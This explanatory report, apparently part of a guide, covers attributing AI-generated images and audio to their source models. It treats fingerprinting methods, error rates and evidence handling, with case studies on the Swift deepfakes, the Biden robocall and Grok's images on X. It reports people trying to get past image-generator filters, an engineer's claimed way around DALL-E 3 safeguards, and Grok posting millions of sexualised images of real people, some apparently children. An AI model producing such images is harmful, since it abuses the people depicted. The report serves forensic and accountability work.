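The software was trained on ordinary photographs passed through an artificial decoder, not on pictures from real generators. The decoder reassembles itself at random from interchangeable parts, with about 1.65 trillion possible combinations, and each combination leaves a slightly different pattern on a photograph. The software removes the visible content, converts the remaining noise into a spectrum of coarse and fine patterns, and learns to judge whether two spectra come from the same combination. Similarly, a person who has seen enough faces can tell whether two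 photographs show the same stranger.

To check a suspected model, the investigator collects pictures from it, 100 by default, and compares the picture in question with each. The score is the average of these comparisons. The AUC was 94.05 percent on DMDetection, a test collection with ten generators, and 83.05 percent on AIGCBenchmark, which has nine mostly newer ones. The only earlier tool built for the same task did no better than chance on either. Results again varied by suspected model, with 96.9 percent for ADM but 76.4 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the result depended strongly on which other model the pictures came from.

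The paper also shows that such a test can easily measure what an image depicts instead of which model made it. When Fei and colleagues compared generators trained on human faces with generators trained on animals, CLIP, a general-purpose image model, often separated them perfectly because it was distinguishing faces from animals. When two different generators both produced human faces, CLIP's AUC could drop to 30 percent.

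This approach is attractive for a hosted model because anyone with an account can collect 100 harmless pictures. The IWF could in principle compare its 16 images with lawful output from Grok Imagine. But the paper reports no test of compressed pictures, so it doesn't show how well the tool would work on files from a forum.

### Larger tests

The most accurate method in the recent literature is also one of the simplest. Livne and colleagues cut each picture into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, used a small neural network to predict which generator made each square, and combined the predictions. With 750 training pictures per generator, the method identified the generator of 98.9 percent of pictures in DRAGON, a controlled collection from 25 generators. It was right for 95.0 percent of pictures in OpenFake, which contains pictures that real users made with 27 generators and varied settings. Using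 only one square per picture, it was 92 percent accurate on DRAGON.

When the finer half of the detail was filtered out of the DRAGON pictures, the network's accuracy fell to 13.8 percent. Without the coarser half, which carries most of the visible content, it was still 46.1 percent. In another experiment, real photographs were given the fine texture of a generator's pictures, and the network increasingly attributed them to that generator. A match is therefore evidence about a picture's texture. It doesn't show that the model invented what the picture depicts, and a photograph merely retouched with a generator might match too.

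Compression destroys fine texture first, but training can help. A second version of the network, trained partly on compressed, blurred and resized pictures, relied on coarser texture. It was still 83.3 percent accurate without the finer half of the detail, and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean files. The researchers never applied two kinds of damage to the same picture, so the effect of repeated processing is unknown.

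*ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei et al., 2026) compared many attribution methods on about 640,000 images, including output from 31 generators, 14 of them commercial. Compression made some methods far less accurate and hardly affected others. At JPEG quality 65, HiFi-Net's accuracy fell from 96.8 percent on clean files to 16.0 percent, while RepMix's fell only from 90.0 to 89.8 percent. A monitor who chose between the two by their accuracy on clean files would therefore have picked the one that fails on compressed images.

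Attribution methods are also less accurate on unfamiliar subject matter, whatever the file format. When Mou and colleagues trained the methods on pictures of one kind, such as cats or bedrooms, and tested them on other kinds, HiFi-Net averaged 56.4 percent. A standard image classifier fell from 89.7 percent in the ordinary test to 22.1 percent. An attribution tool for CSAM would always face this problem, because it would have to learn from lawful pictures and then work on very different ones.

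### When the true model is missing from the list

The high accuracies in these studies mostly come from closed-set tests, in which the true generator is always one of the candidates. A closed-set classifier scores every model on its list and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the list contains models A, B and C, and somebody submits a picture from Heron, which is not on the list. The scores might be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the classifier returns B, because it cannot answer "none of these". The 0.7 means only that the picture resembles B's output more than A's or C's. Even an ordinary photograph gets a generator's name if the list has no entry for photographs. A retrieval system like LIDA has the same limitation when it takes the label of the nearest picture, since some picture in the library is always nearest.

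An open-set method can reject all the candidate models, usually by setting a minimum score and answering "unknown" if no model reaches it. Livne and colleagues tested this on five random splits of the OpenFake generators, each time training their network on 17 generators and showing it pictures from the other ten. They set the minimum so that 95 percent of pictures from known generators would pass. The network rejected 99 percent of the pictures from Imagen 4 and 69 percent of those from Midjourney 7, but only 13 percent of those from Grok 2 and 3 percent of those from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6. It attributed the rest, with high confidence, to models that had not made them.

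If a newspaper had used this network before anyone added Grok 2 to the list, it would have attributed 87 percent of Grok 2's pictures to the wrong model. Raising the minimum score would prevent more of these errors but would also reject more pictures from models on the list.

Once somebody has sample images from a new generator, they can quickly update a network to recognize it. Livne and colleagues updated theirs in less than two minutes. But somebody first has to know that the generator exists, and a public list is unlikely to include many of the adapted models that offenders share on forums.

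Methods that check one suspect model at a time, such as AEDR and the tool by Fei and colleagues, do not have to pick one of the suspects, since they can reject them all. They can still wrongly attribute an image to a suspect when it came from a model nobody considered, especially one closely related to that suspect.

### Derivative models and shared parts

People who adapt an open-weight image model usually retrain the part that produces the latent code and leave the autoencoder unchanged, so a test of the autoencoder cannot distinguish the adapted model from its base. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* demonstrates this with three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 whose autoencoders are byte-for-byte identical. SpCon's AUC for distinguishing the Medium version from the Large was between 50 and 55 percent, which is close to chance. The original AEDR evaluation left out its one near-identical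 pair, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and its base version, so its 95.1 percent result doesn't show how well AEDR handles such pairs.

*DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second stage to AEDR to tell closely related models apart. AEDR first narrows the search to a family of models. The second stage then adds noise to the encoded picture and has each model in the family predict that noise, which is the task diffusion models are trained on. The model that made the picture tends to make the smallest errors. On pictures from 24 models in six families, the two stages together identified the right model 89.11 percent of the time. The second stage requires the weights of every candidate and always picks one of them, so it would attribute a picture from a private derivative outside that set to a related model.

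Family resemblance between models can also appear when researchers aren't looking for it. Livne and colleagues averaged what their network had learned about each generator and grouped the averages by similarity. Seven of the eight models they count as the Flux family formed one branch, and the five versions of Stable Diffusion XL formed another. But the Flux branch included HiDream, which Mou and colleagues list among the independently developed models. It is there because it reuses Flux's autoencoder. A family match may show only that two developers used the same component.

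Suppose a tool traces the picture of the town councillor to Heron. The website, the downloaded weights and a derivative model all use the same decoder, so they leave much the same fingerprint, and the website's filter leaves no mark on a picture that gets through. A match to the base model therefore supports the model premise, at least for the Heron family, but gives no evidence about the filters on the hosted service.

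For a model whose weights have never been public, a reliable match would be good evidence for the route as well.

### How much a match is worth

After a match, the probability that the suspected model made the picture depends on the strength of the match and on how probable that was beforehand. The likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false match rate, measures the strength of the match. If a tool has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false match rate of 1 percent, a match is 90 times as likely when the model made the picture as when it didn't.

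Suppose the suspected model made 100 of 10,000 pictures from a forum, or 1 percent. The tool correctly matches 90 of these to the model, but it also wrongly matches 1 percent of the other 9,900, or 99 pictures. Of the 189 matches, 90 are right, or about 48 percent, so even with a tool this accurate, a match is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

If compression lowers the hit rate to 70 percent and raises the false match rate to 5 percent, the tool matches 70 of the model's 100 pictures and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 12 percent of its matches are right. Matches are more reliable when the monitor has good independent reasons to suspect the model. If 5,000 of the 10,000 pictures came from the model, the same weakened tool would give 3,500 correct matches and 250 false ones, so about 93 percent would be right.

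| Hit rate | False match rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability before | Probability after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 1% | about 48% |
| 70% | 5% | 14 | 1% | about 12% |
| 70% | 5% | 14 | 50% | about 93% |

The starting probability has to come from other evidence, such as a caption, the date of the picture, or how widely people use the model. For the IWF's 16 images, it would depend mostly on how much one believes the man who posted them. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance he was telling the truth would find a match fairly convincing, but someone who gives his word no weight might still have doubts.

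On platform images, AEDR has a measured hit rate of 23.7 percent at a false match rate of 1 percent, a ratio of about 24. A match would therefore raise a starting probability of 1 percent to about 19 percent. The low hit rate matters more when there is no match. A failure to match lowers a probability of 50 percent to about 5 percent on clean files, but only to about 44 percent on platform images. It would therefore be weak evidence for a provider claiming that its model did not make a platform image, because the test misses most of the platform images that the model did make.

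These calculations treat the false match rate as one number, but it depends on the picture's actual source. The AEDR test for Kandinsky 2.1 wrongly accepted 43 percent of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as Kandinsky's, but only 10 percent of those from VQ-Diffusion. If a derivative has the same autoencoder as its base model, the false match rate should be about as high as the hit rate. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so a match gives almost no reason to favor either model as the source. Before relying on a published error rate, a monitor should therefore identify the other plausible sources of the picture and check whether the test included them.

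For the same reason, the 16 matches are not independent pieces of evidence. If the images all came from one unlisted model that resembles Grok Imagine, the tool would probably make the same mistake on every one. Multiplying together 16 ratios of 90 would therefore give a near certainty that the evidence doesn't support.

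## Two fakes traced to their source: the Taylor Swift images and the Biden voice call

Investigators can sometimes trace a fake even when the file reveals little about the model behind it. They start where the public saw it and work back through earlier copies, accounts and companies to the person who made it. Journalists and officials tried this with two fakes from the same week of January 2024. One was a phone call that used a copy of President Joe Biden's voice to tell Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary election. Within five weeks of the call, the public knew who had ordered it and who had made the audio. The other fake was a group of sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift. Many reports blamed Microsoft's image generator, but nearly three years after the images spread, neither Microsoft nor any regulator or court appears to have confirmed where they came from.

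### How reporters traced the Swift images

The images spread widely on X on Wednesday 24 January. The next day 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that they had come from a group on the messaging app Telegram dedicated to abusive images of women. According to an excerpt in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, 404 Media's reporters had seen the same images in the group a day before they spread on X. They also found that "at least one tool the group uses" was a free Microsoft image generator. This was Designer, which runs partly on OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

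Graphika, a firm that studies social networks, traced the images further back, to the message board 4chan. Its analysts found a thread with a challenge to get lewd pictures of famous women past the filters of image generators. The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) reports that the thread covered DALL-E and Microsoft's Designer and Bing Image Creator. Participants treated it as a game and complimented each other's results. Many other women appeared there more often than Swift.

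The thread's first explicit AI picture of Swift dates from 6 January. The Daily Mail found that a website for sexualised pictures of celebrities had posted the Swift images on 15 January. According to Graphika, they reached Telegram on about 17 January and X a day later, almost a week before they went viral. NBC New York noticed a watermark on the images that pointed to a website known for fake nudes of celebrities, possibly the one the Daily Mail found. The watermark was a visible logo, not the hidden kind that a provider embeds, so it showed only that the copies had passed through the site.

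These dates put the known copies in order, but an older copy may have vanished before anyone looked. The picture from 6 January may not be one of those that later went viral. Even tracing the images to the 4chan thread with certainty would not show which generator made them, because the thread covered several.

404 Media had shown that the images came through a group whose members used Designer. Nobody had shown that Designer made these particular images, but other publications soon treated this as fact. Platformer wrote that Designer "created the images", and the Columbia Journalism Review credited 404 Media with reporting that Designer had generated them. 404 Media's own headline, *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, made the same claim, but the article said only that the images came from places where people were using Designer to make pictures of celebrities.

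The images themselves gave little evidence of which tool had made them. NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media* reports that Reality Defender, a company that sells detection software, was 90 percent confident that they came from a diffusion model. The company did not try to work out which one, and most popular image generators at the time were diffusion models. A fingerprint test might have pointed to DALL-E 3, but it would probably have been hard to use one to tell Designer from other services that run the same model.

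OpenAI denied that the images came from its own services. In the New York Times, the denial covers its "tools" in general. In CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*, it covers only ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface, which lets other companies' software use its models. Designer was Microsoft's service, so if the CBS version is accurate, OpenAI's denial and the claim about Designer could both be true.

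The link to Designer therefore rates as "consistent with the evidence" on the attribution scale. Members of the group used Designer, and some were trying to make this kind of picture, but the images could have come from another generator.

### Microsoft's repair and an engineer's warning

Platformer reported that Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story spreading. On Friday 26 January the company told 404 Media that it was investigating, and by the following Monday it had added further protections to Designer. A spokesperson told GeekWire that Microsoft had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution" when the images' origin was still unclear. According to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*, the company said it had found no evidence that the images were made with Designer. After Graphika published its findings,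 Microsoft said it was still investigating, but it does not appear to have announced a result.

Microsoft's tightening of Designer's filters is weak evidence that the Swift images were made with Designer. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs, and the same caution makes sense here. 4chan users were openly trying to get around the filters, so Microsoft had good reason to tighten them whether or not the Swift images had passed through them. The change is better evidence that the filters had gaps of some kind. A monitor could have proved that without tracing the Swift images, by recording which requests succeeded before the change and which failed after it.

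Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had already told his managers on 1 December 2023 that he had found a way around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. They told him to file a report in an internal security system. The system's staff closed the report the same day because it did not concern Microsoft's own network or accounts, and suggested that he tell OpenAI. He did so on 9 December and got no answer. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. He deleted the letter after, by his account, Microsoft's legal department demanded it. On 30 January 2024, after the Swift images had spread, he wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general.

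Microsoft replied that it had investigated and that Jones's techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image generators. OpenAI said much the same about its own systems. Jones said that as of that evening nobody at Microsoft had contacted him to discuss his concerns.

These accounts could both be true. A request can get past a model's own refusals and still fail because another filter blocks the finished picture. The companies may also have considered some pictures acceptable that Jones considered harmful. Their statements gave no details of the tests, so outsiders could not tell whether either explanation was right. Jones did not claim to know how anyone had made the Swift images, but he called them an example of the type of abuse he had worried about. His warning is evidence of what Microsoft had heard by December, and of how hard even an insider found it to get a safeguard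 failure examined.

In March 2024 he sent a broader complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Fortune (2024) quotes his concern that Copilot Designer, a Microsoft tool derived from DALL-E 3, added harmful content to pictures "despite a benign request from the user". Microsoft's January reply doesn't address this concern, because a user who gets harmful pictures from an innocent request hasn't bypassed anything.

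Some of 4chan's users have since moved to tools that no provider can fix. In *Abusing Athletes*, Graphika analyst López G. found that they used LoRAs and models running on their own computers to make sexual images of female athletes during the 2026 Winter Olympics.

### Who arranged the Biden call

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of people answered phone calls from a voice that sounded like Biden's. It told them to "save your vote" for November and used one of his favourite words, "malarkey". The caller ID showed the number of the household of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was running a write-in campaign for Biden and had nothing to do with the calls.

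The consultant behind them, Steve Kramer, wrongly believed that this false number, a trick called spoofing, made the call untraceable. The caller supplies the number shown on the screen, but each phone company on the call's route also records which company passed the call to it. An investigator can start with the company that delivered the call and ask each one in turn, back to the first company on the route. In the United States, an industry body called the Industry Traceback Group does this work.

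The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, gives the result of the trace. It led to Lingo Telecom, the first carrier to handle a number of the calls. Lingo said it had received them from Life Corp. Life said that Voice Broadcasting, a related firm that sends recorded messages, had used Life's equipment, and that the client was Kramer. The traceback group's evidence is dated 31 January and Life's is dated 7 February, so the telephone records led to Kramer 17 days after the calls.

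Journalists traced the call to Kramer by another route. On 23 February, NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) reported that Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, said he had made the audio for Kramer. Carpenter showed reporters text messages, call logs and payments of $150 from an account in the name of Kramer's father. On the morning the story of the fake call broke, Kramer had texted Carpenter a link to it with the message "Shhhhhhh". Carpenter said he had not known how Kramer would use the recording.

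Three days later Kramer publicly accepted responsibility, saying he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The FCC also obtained his emails, which show that he sent Carpenter the script at 8:57 a.m. on 20 January and received two versions of the audio at 10:13.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. Its investigators checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and found the false number on every one. The FCC charged $1,000 for each checked call, then doubled the total because the conduct was serious. At the same rate, the full set would have cost Kramer about $19 million. The offence was transmitting a false caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, which doesn't depend on what the call says or whether the voice is AI-generated, but the FCC gave the misuse of AI as one reason for the increased penalty.

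A jury considered the same conduct and acquitted Kramer of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) announced the indictment on 23 May 2024, and New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported the verdict on 13 June 2025. Kramer admitted in court that he had organised the call, so the verdict casts no doubt on who arranged it. Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) reported his defence, which was that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, and that Biden was not a declared candidate and was never named in the message.

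A civil court then ruled against Kramer. The League of Women Voters and three voters had sued him and the telephone companies. Life and Voice Broadcasting acknowledged in a settlement, published by the League of Women Voters (2025), that their former client Kramer had orchestrated the call. Kramer never responded to the lawsuit. A magistrate judge explained in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) that the acquittal did not protect him, because the civil claims rested on other statutes and needed only to be more likely true than not. She recommended $7,500 for each voter and an injunction against similar calls. A district judge approved both on 21 November 2025 in the same court's *Order* (2025).

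This judgment adds little to the evidence, because when defendants don't respond, an American court treats the factual claims against them as true without testing them at a trial. The emails, the companies' records and Kramer's own admission are much better proof. Kramer has said he won't pay the FCC's fine. He has also said he won't pay the voters' damages, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

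### Which model spoke

The telephone records don't show which software produced the voice. The emails show that Carpenter supplied the audio, but not how he made it. For the first month, anyone trying to identify the model had only recordings of the call, and a phone line removes much of the detail in speech, as a social platform does with pictures.

The New Hampshire attorney general's office gave Bloomberg reporters a copy of the recording on 22 January. The reporters ran it through a public tool from ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells software that generates speech and copies voices. The tool is supposed to recognise the company's own output. It put the likelihood that the recording was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs at 2 percent (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account*). Other detectors identified the recording as fake but could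 not name the software that made it.

Three days later Pindrop, a company that sells protection against voice fraud, published a much more confident answer. Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, describes a method that works roughly like this:

1. Remove silence, noise and music from the 39-second recording, and reduce it to 8,000 samples a second, about the quality of a phone line.
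2. Divide it into 155 segments of a quarter of a second, and score each one for signs of synthetic speech.
3. Use a neural network to turn the sound into a "fakeprint", a list of numbers that should preserve the traces of a speech generator and discard the rest.
4. Compare the fakeprint with those of 122 text-to-speech systems.

Pindrop found a 99 percent likelihood that the voice came from "ElevenLabs or a TTS system using similar components" (TTS is text-to-speech). The voice could therefore have come from another product, because speech generators can share components, as image generators share autoencoders. Pindrop's post also gives no rate of false matches for phone recordings and no results for systems outside the 122, so a reader cannot convert the 99 percent into a likelihood ratio. The 155 quarter-second segments add up to 38.75 seconds, nearly the whole clip, so either the segments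 overlap or the filtering removed almost nothing.

Pindrop then ran its cleaned copy through the ElevenLabs tool and got 84 percent, as did Bloomberg's reporters when they repeated the test with the same copy. Before cleaning, the same speech had scored 2 percent on the same tool. The cleaning may have raised the score by removing interference from the phone line. But a moderator on the ElevenLabs support channel had said the tool could recognise the company's audio only in the raw file, and neither copy was the raw file. If the moderator was right, the 2 percent result is unreliable, and the 84 percent result is probably less reliable than it looks. One expert, V. S. Subrahmanian, told PolitiFact, "You cannot rely on audio deepfake detectors today".

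Pindrop also had a commercial interest in the case. Its post ended by inviting readers to become customers, and the company later cited the call when it announced an election monitoring service. NBC New York described Pindrop as a rival of ElevenLabs. A firm in this position benefits from giving a quick, confident answer in a famous case, which is a good reason to ask for its error rates, although later evidence supports its answer.

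The most important piece of that evidence came unofficially from inside ElevenLabs, when an unnamed person told Bloomberg that the company had traced the fake to its creator and suspended the user's account. ElevenLabs would not comment on specific incidents. Only ElevenLabs could look up which account had generated the audio, so public confirmation from the company would have been close to proof. A month later Carpenter showed NBC that ElevenLabs had closed his account "due to unusual activity". He said the closure came days after the story broke, which fits Bloomberg's report, although the notice did not mention Biden.

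Carpenter said he made the audio in less than 20 minutes for $1. He spoke after Pindrop had publicly named ElevenLabs, so he could have learned the company's name from the news. But he also had what he said was the original audio file, which appeared more complete and of better quality than the recordings of the call. He showed the reporters his method using one of their own voices, to avoid breaking the company's rules against cloning people without permission. The demonstration showed that the method could copy a voice, but not whether ElevenLabs would still have accepted Biden's.

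The FCC's order states that Carpenter used ElevenLabs, but it cites only Pindrop's post and an NBC story for this, so it does not raise the attribution to the highest grade, a finding by a regulator. The FCC did its own work on who arranged the call but relied on others to identify the model, which had no bearing on the offence. Its order is therefore not a third independent source alongside Pindrop and NBC. Carpenter's own account, his file and the closed account still make ElevenLabs very likely, but without a public statement from the company, the attribution falls just short of "confirmed by the provider".

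It is less clear whether a safeguard failed. ElevenLabs prohibited cloning a voice without permission, but allowed clones of politicians if listeners could tell they were parody. Customers had to pay for voice cloning by credit card, which helps to identify them afterwards. The company's chief executive had said it would remove recordings that impersonated people without permission, and five of its 40 staff moderated content. These measures would not necessarily have stopped someone from making a fake recording of Biden. If nothing else stood in Carpenter's way, there was no safeguard to fail, and closing his account did not add one. In the Swift case, by contrast, Microsoft plainly had filters against such images, but nobody has proved that these images got past them.

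### Keeping the evidence sound

Both investigations depended on copies that somebody had saved. The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2020, is a guide to saving such material so that a court can rely on it. Its main readers are investigators of war crimes and human rights abuses, but its advice is equally useful to a journalist investigating a fake picture.

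Under the protocol, the investigator records the full web address and the time of collection, and saves the whole page, including its source code, pictures and videos. Comments and the name of the posting account are also worth keeping. In the Swift case, The Verge reported that one prominent post had more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours, while NBC New York reported 27 million views in 19 hours. These may be different posts, or one post that reporters checked at different times. X removed the material, so readers can no longer find out, but a saved page marked with the time of collection would have shown which.

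A link without a saved copy of the page is unreliable, even in official documents. The League's lawyers gave the court a link to the FCC's order against Kramer, but the magistrate judge found that it led to a different FCC order. The FCC's order also dates the announcement of Kramer's indictment to 24 May 2024, while the state's press release is dated 23 May. Neither error affected the outcome, but a similar date error in the timeline of the Swift images could reverse the order of two sites and make the site that copied the images look like their source.

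After saving a file, the investigator computes its hash and stores the hash separately. Hotlines use hashes to find known pictures, but a hash also shows whether anyone has altered a file, because even a tiny change gives a completely different result. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the hash of a recording in court matches the one from the day it was collected, the recording has not changed in between, though the match doesn't show that it was genuine when collected. Hashes wouldn't have helped much to link the Swift images on Telegram to those on X, because re-encoding changes a picture's hash, so somebody has to save both copies and compare what they show.

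The investigator also records everyone who handles the file and what they do to it, which lawyers call the chain of custody. The Biden recording went from the attorney general's office to Bloomberg, and the cleaned version came from Pindrop. Because cleaning raised the score from 2 percent to 84 percent, an outsider who wants to repeat the test needs both files, their hashes and a list of every processing step. The unaltered copy should stay in storage while analysts work on duplicates. The FCC kept a similar record for the telephone evidence. Its footnotes give the date and often the minute of each email, cite interviews by their position in the recording, and refer to a staff member's signed declaration explaining how they checked the 3,000 calls.

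Storing a document securely doesn't show that its contents are true, so the protocol also has investigators verify what they collect. The best check is usually a source that had no contact with the original one. Kramer's emails told Voice Broadcasting to begin at 6:15 p.m. At about 6:17 the former party chair, who knew nothing of the plan, got a call from someone puzzled by a political message they had just received from the same number. Life's records show that the last call went out at 7:12. They also show 9,581 calls in total, while the authorities had estimated between 5,000 and 25,000 and Kramer remembered 5,000. Carpenter said he had deleted his emails with Kramer at Kramer's request, but Kramer still had his copies, and the FCC got them from him after sending him a subpoena.

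Nobody checked the claim about Designer in this way. 404 Media and Graphika traced the images only as far as anonymous users, and the publications that named Designer as the source were mostly repeating or extending 404 Media's findings. Microsoft's logs would have allowed an independent check. Someone who had saved an original picture from the 4chan thread, along with its posting time, could have asked the company to look for a matching output from shortly before then. A match would have confirmed the link. If Microsoft had complete logs and found no match, it would have had a much better defence than saying it had seen no evidence.

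## Counting Grok's images on X

In the winter of 2025–26, the chatbot Grok posted pictures on X from its own account, @Grok, so nobody had to trace them back to it. Users mentioned the account under somebody's photograph and asked for a changed version, which appeared as a public reply, often directly beneath the request. A comment from the University of Oxford (2026) pointed out that people could therefore create a sexualised picture of someone without consent and immediately spread it to a huge audience. The public replies also gave outsiders a large collection of one service's outputs to study, which they rarely get. Three groups used this collection to estimate how many of the pictures showed people sexualised or barely dressed, and arrived at 53, 65 and 41 percent.

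### Attribution by publishing account

Normally only the provider's own systems can post from @Grok, so the source of a picture in one of its replies is about as certain as if the provider had acknowledged it, even if nobody at the company has looked at it. The post supports both the model premise and the route premise, since the picture came through the hosted service. It also records the time, and the request above it shows what the user wanted and which account asked. In the Swift case, reporters tried to reconstruct such links but never finished.

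Researchers who study other sites have to sort images before counting them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan board where people request fake nudes, used one classifier to find explicit images, a second to find fully synthetic ones, and a third to find photographs with only parts of the body altered. Each classifier's mistakes carry over into the final count, and the sorting does not show which model made an image. Like the IWF, the Dutch hotline Offlimits has difficulty tracing images to Grok. It sued xAI and X in February 2026, but admits in a footnote to its *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026) that it cannot determine whether the abuse material its analysts assess came from Grok.

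The companies' defence in that case concerned responsibility for the images rather than their origin. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) records their argument that it is the user who generates the picture and "uses Grok as a tool".

The account name identifies the service but not the model version or the image generator behind it. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* names the generator as Aurora, an xAI model paired with Grok. The account also doesn't include pictures that people made in Grok's app or on its website, which they could keep private or post under their own names.

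### Three studies

The Paris non-profit AI Forensics published the first count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January 2026. It covers 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok and 20,000 images that Grok made for about 8,500 users, all from 25 December to 1 January and not filtered for content. Bouchaud used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to label each image for details such as whether it showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether the person was in "minimal attire", for example underwear or a bikini. By these labels, 53 percent of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. In 2 percent of the images somebody appeared to be 18 or younger, though not necessarily in minimal attire. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 of barely dressed girls or young women, some of them very young.

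The other two studies appeared on 22 January. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), used a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days. An AI tool marked 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised. To find children, the researchers used a partly automated search and then checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18, which left 101 images. Each sampled image stands for about 231 in the full set, so the estimates came to 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 of children.

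*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported the New York Times' own count. Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, recorded more than 4.4 million images from @Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of these images, one to find women and one to find sexual content. Links in the article suggest that the models were Grounding DINO, which locates objects in pictures, and OpenAI's moderation tool. The reporters checked a selection by hand and estimated conservatively that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women.

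| | AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | CCDH | New York Times (Conger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000, not a random sample | 20,000, random sample | 525,000 |
| Dates of those images | 25 December–1 January | 29 December–8 January | 1–7 January |
| Classifier | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | An AI tool with an F1 score of 95% | Two AI models |
| Check by hand | 100 images, plus those of apparent minors | Images of apparent children | A selection |
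| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Photorealistic people in sexual positions, angles or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | Women in sexual images |
| Share | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | None | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |

### How much the definitions explain

The New York Times counted only women, which could explain nearly all of the 12-point difference between its share (41 percent, the lowest) and Bouchaud's (53 percent, the middle one). If 81 percent of the people whom Bouchaud's classifier found in minimal attire were women, then about 43 percent of all the images showed women in minimal attire (0.53 × 0.81), which is close to the Times's figure. Some of this agreement is probably luck, because the reporters looked for sexual content rather than minimal attire and covered a later week.

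CCDH's definition is the broadest. It includes men and children, and it counts fully dressed people in sexual poses, whom Bouchaud would not count on that basis. The broader definition alone could explain a higher share, although the dates may also matter. Most of the days in Bouchaud's collection came before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and requests rose sharply.

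The difference between 3.0 and 1.8 million can be broken down in a similar way. CCDH's 65 percent would give about 2.9 million sexualised images over the nine days that the New York Times covered. Counting only images of women, again at 81 percent, leaves about 2.3 million. The remaining half million has to come from the newspaper's narrower definition of a sexual image, its deliberate caution, or classifier errors. This arithmetic is rough because the 81 percent describes a different sample.

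Readers can easily miss these distinctions. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, a news article from the same month, describes the 1.8 million images as showing "men, women, and children". A reader who accepted that description would think the two January totals measured the same thing and that one of them was badly wrong.

Other counts from those weeks vary even more. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January. That is about 160,000 a day, not far below the New York Times' average of 200,000. But the detection company Copyleaks, cited by Indicator, estimated roughly one image a minute on 31 December. Copyleaks counted only pictures it considered non-consensual, and only in the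 stream it observed, so its figure can't be compared with the others.

The totals of 4.4 and 4.6 million matter as much as the percentages, because a 10 percent error in the total would change the estimate by 10 percent. The two totals are at least consistent with each other. CCDH's period starts two days earlier and contains about 200,000 more images, which is possible if Tweet Binder's figure of 311,762 for the nine days up to 30 December is right. X could confirm or correct the totals from its own records, but X and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

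### Sampling error

A sample of 20,000 is large enough to measure a common kind of image very precisely, provided the sample is random. With a share p of 0.65 and a sample size n of 20,000, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.65 × 0.35/20,000) ≈ 0.0034.

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.7 percentage points, each way. For 4.62 million images, that gives a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million.

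The figure for children is much less precise because it depends on only 101 images. A count of rare, independent events typically varies by about its square root, here 10, so another random sample could easily have contained 85 or 115. The 95 percent interval is about 82 to 123 images in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 in total. Even the first digit of the "23,338" repeated in news stories is therefore a little uncertain.

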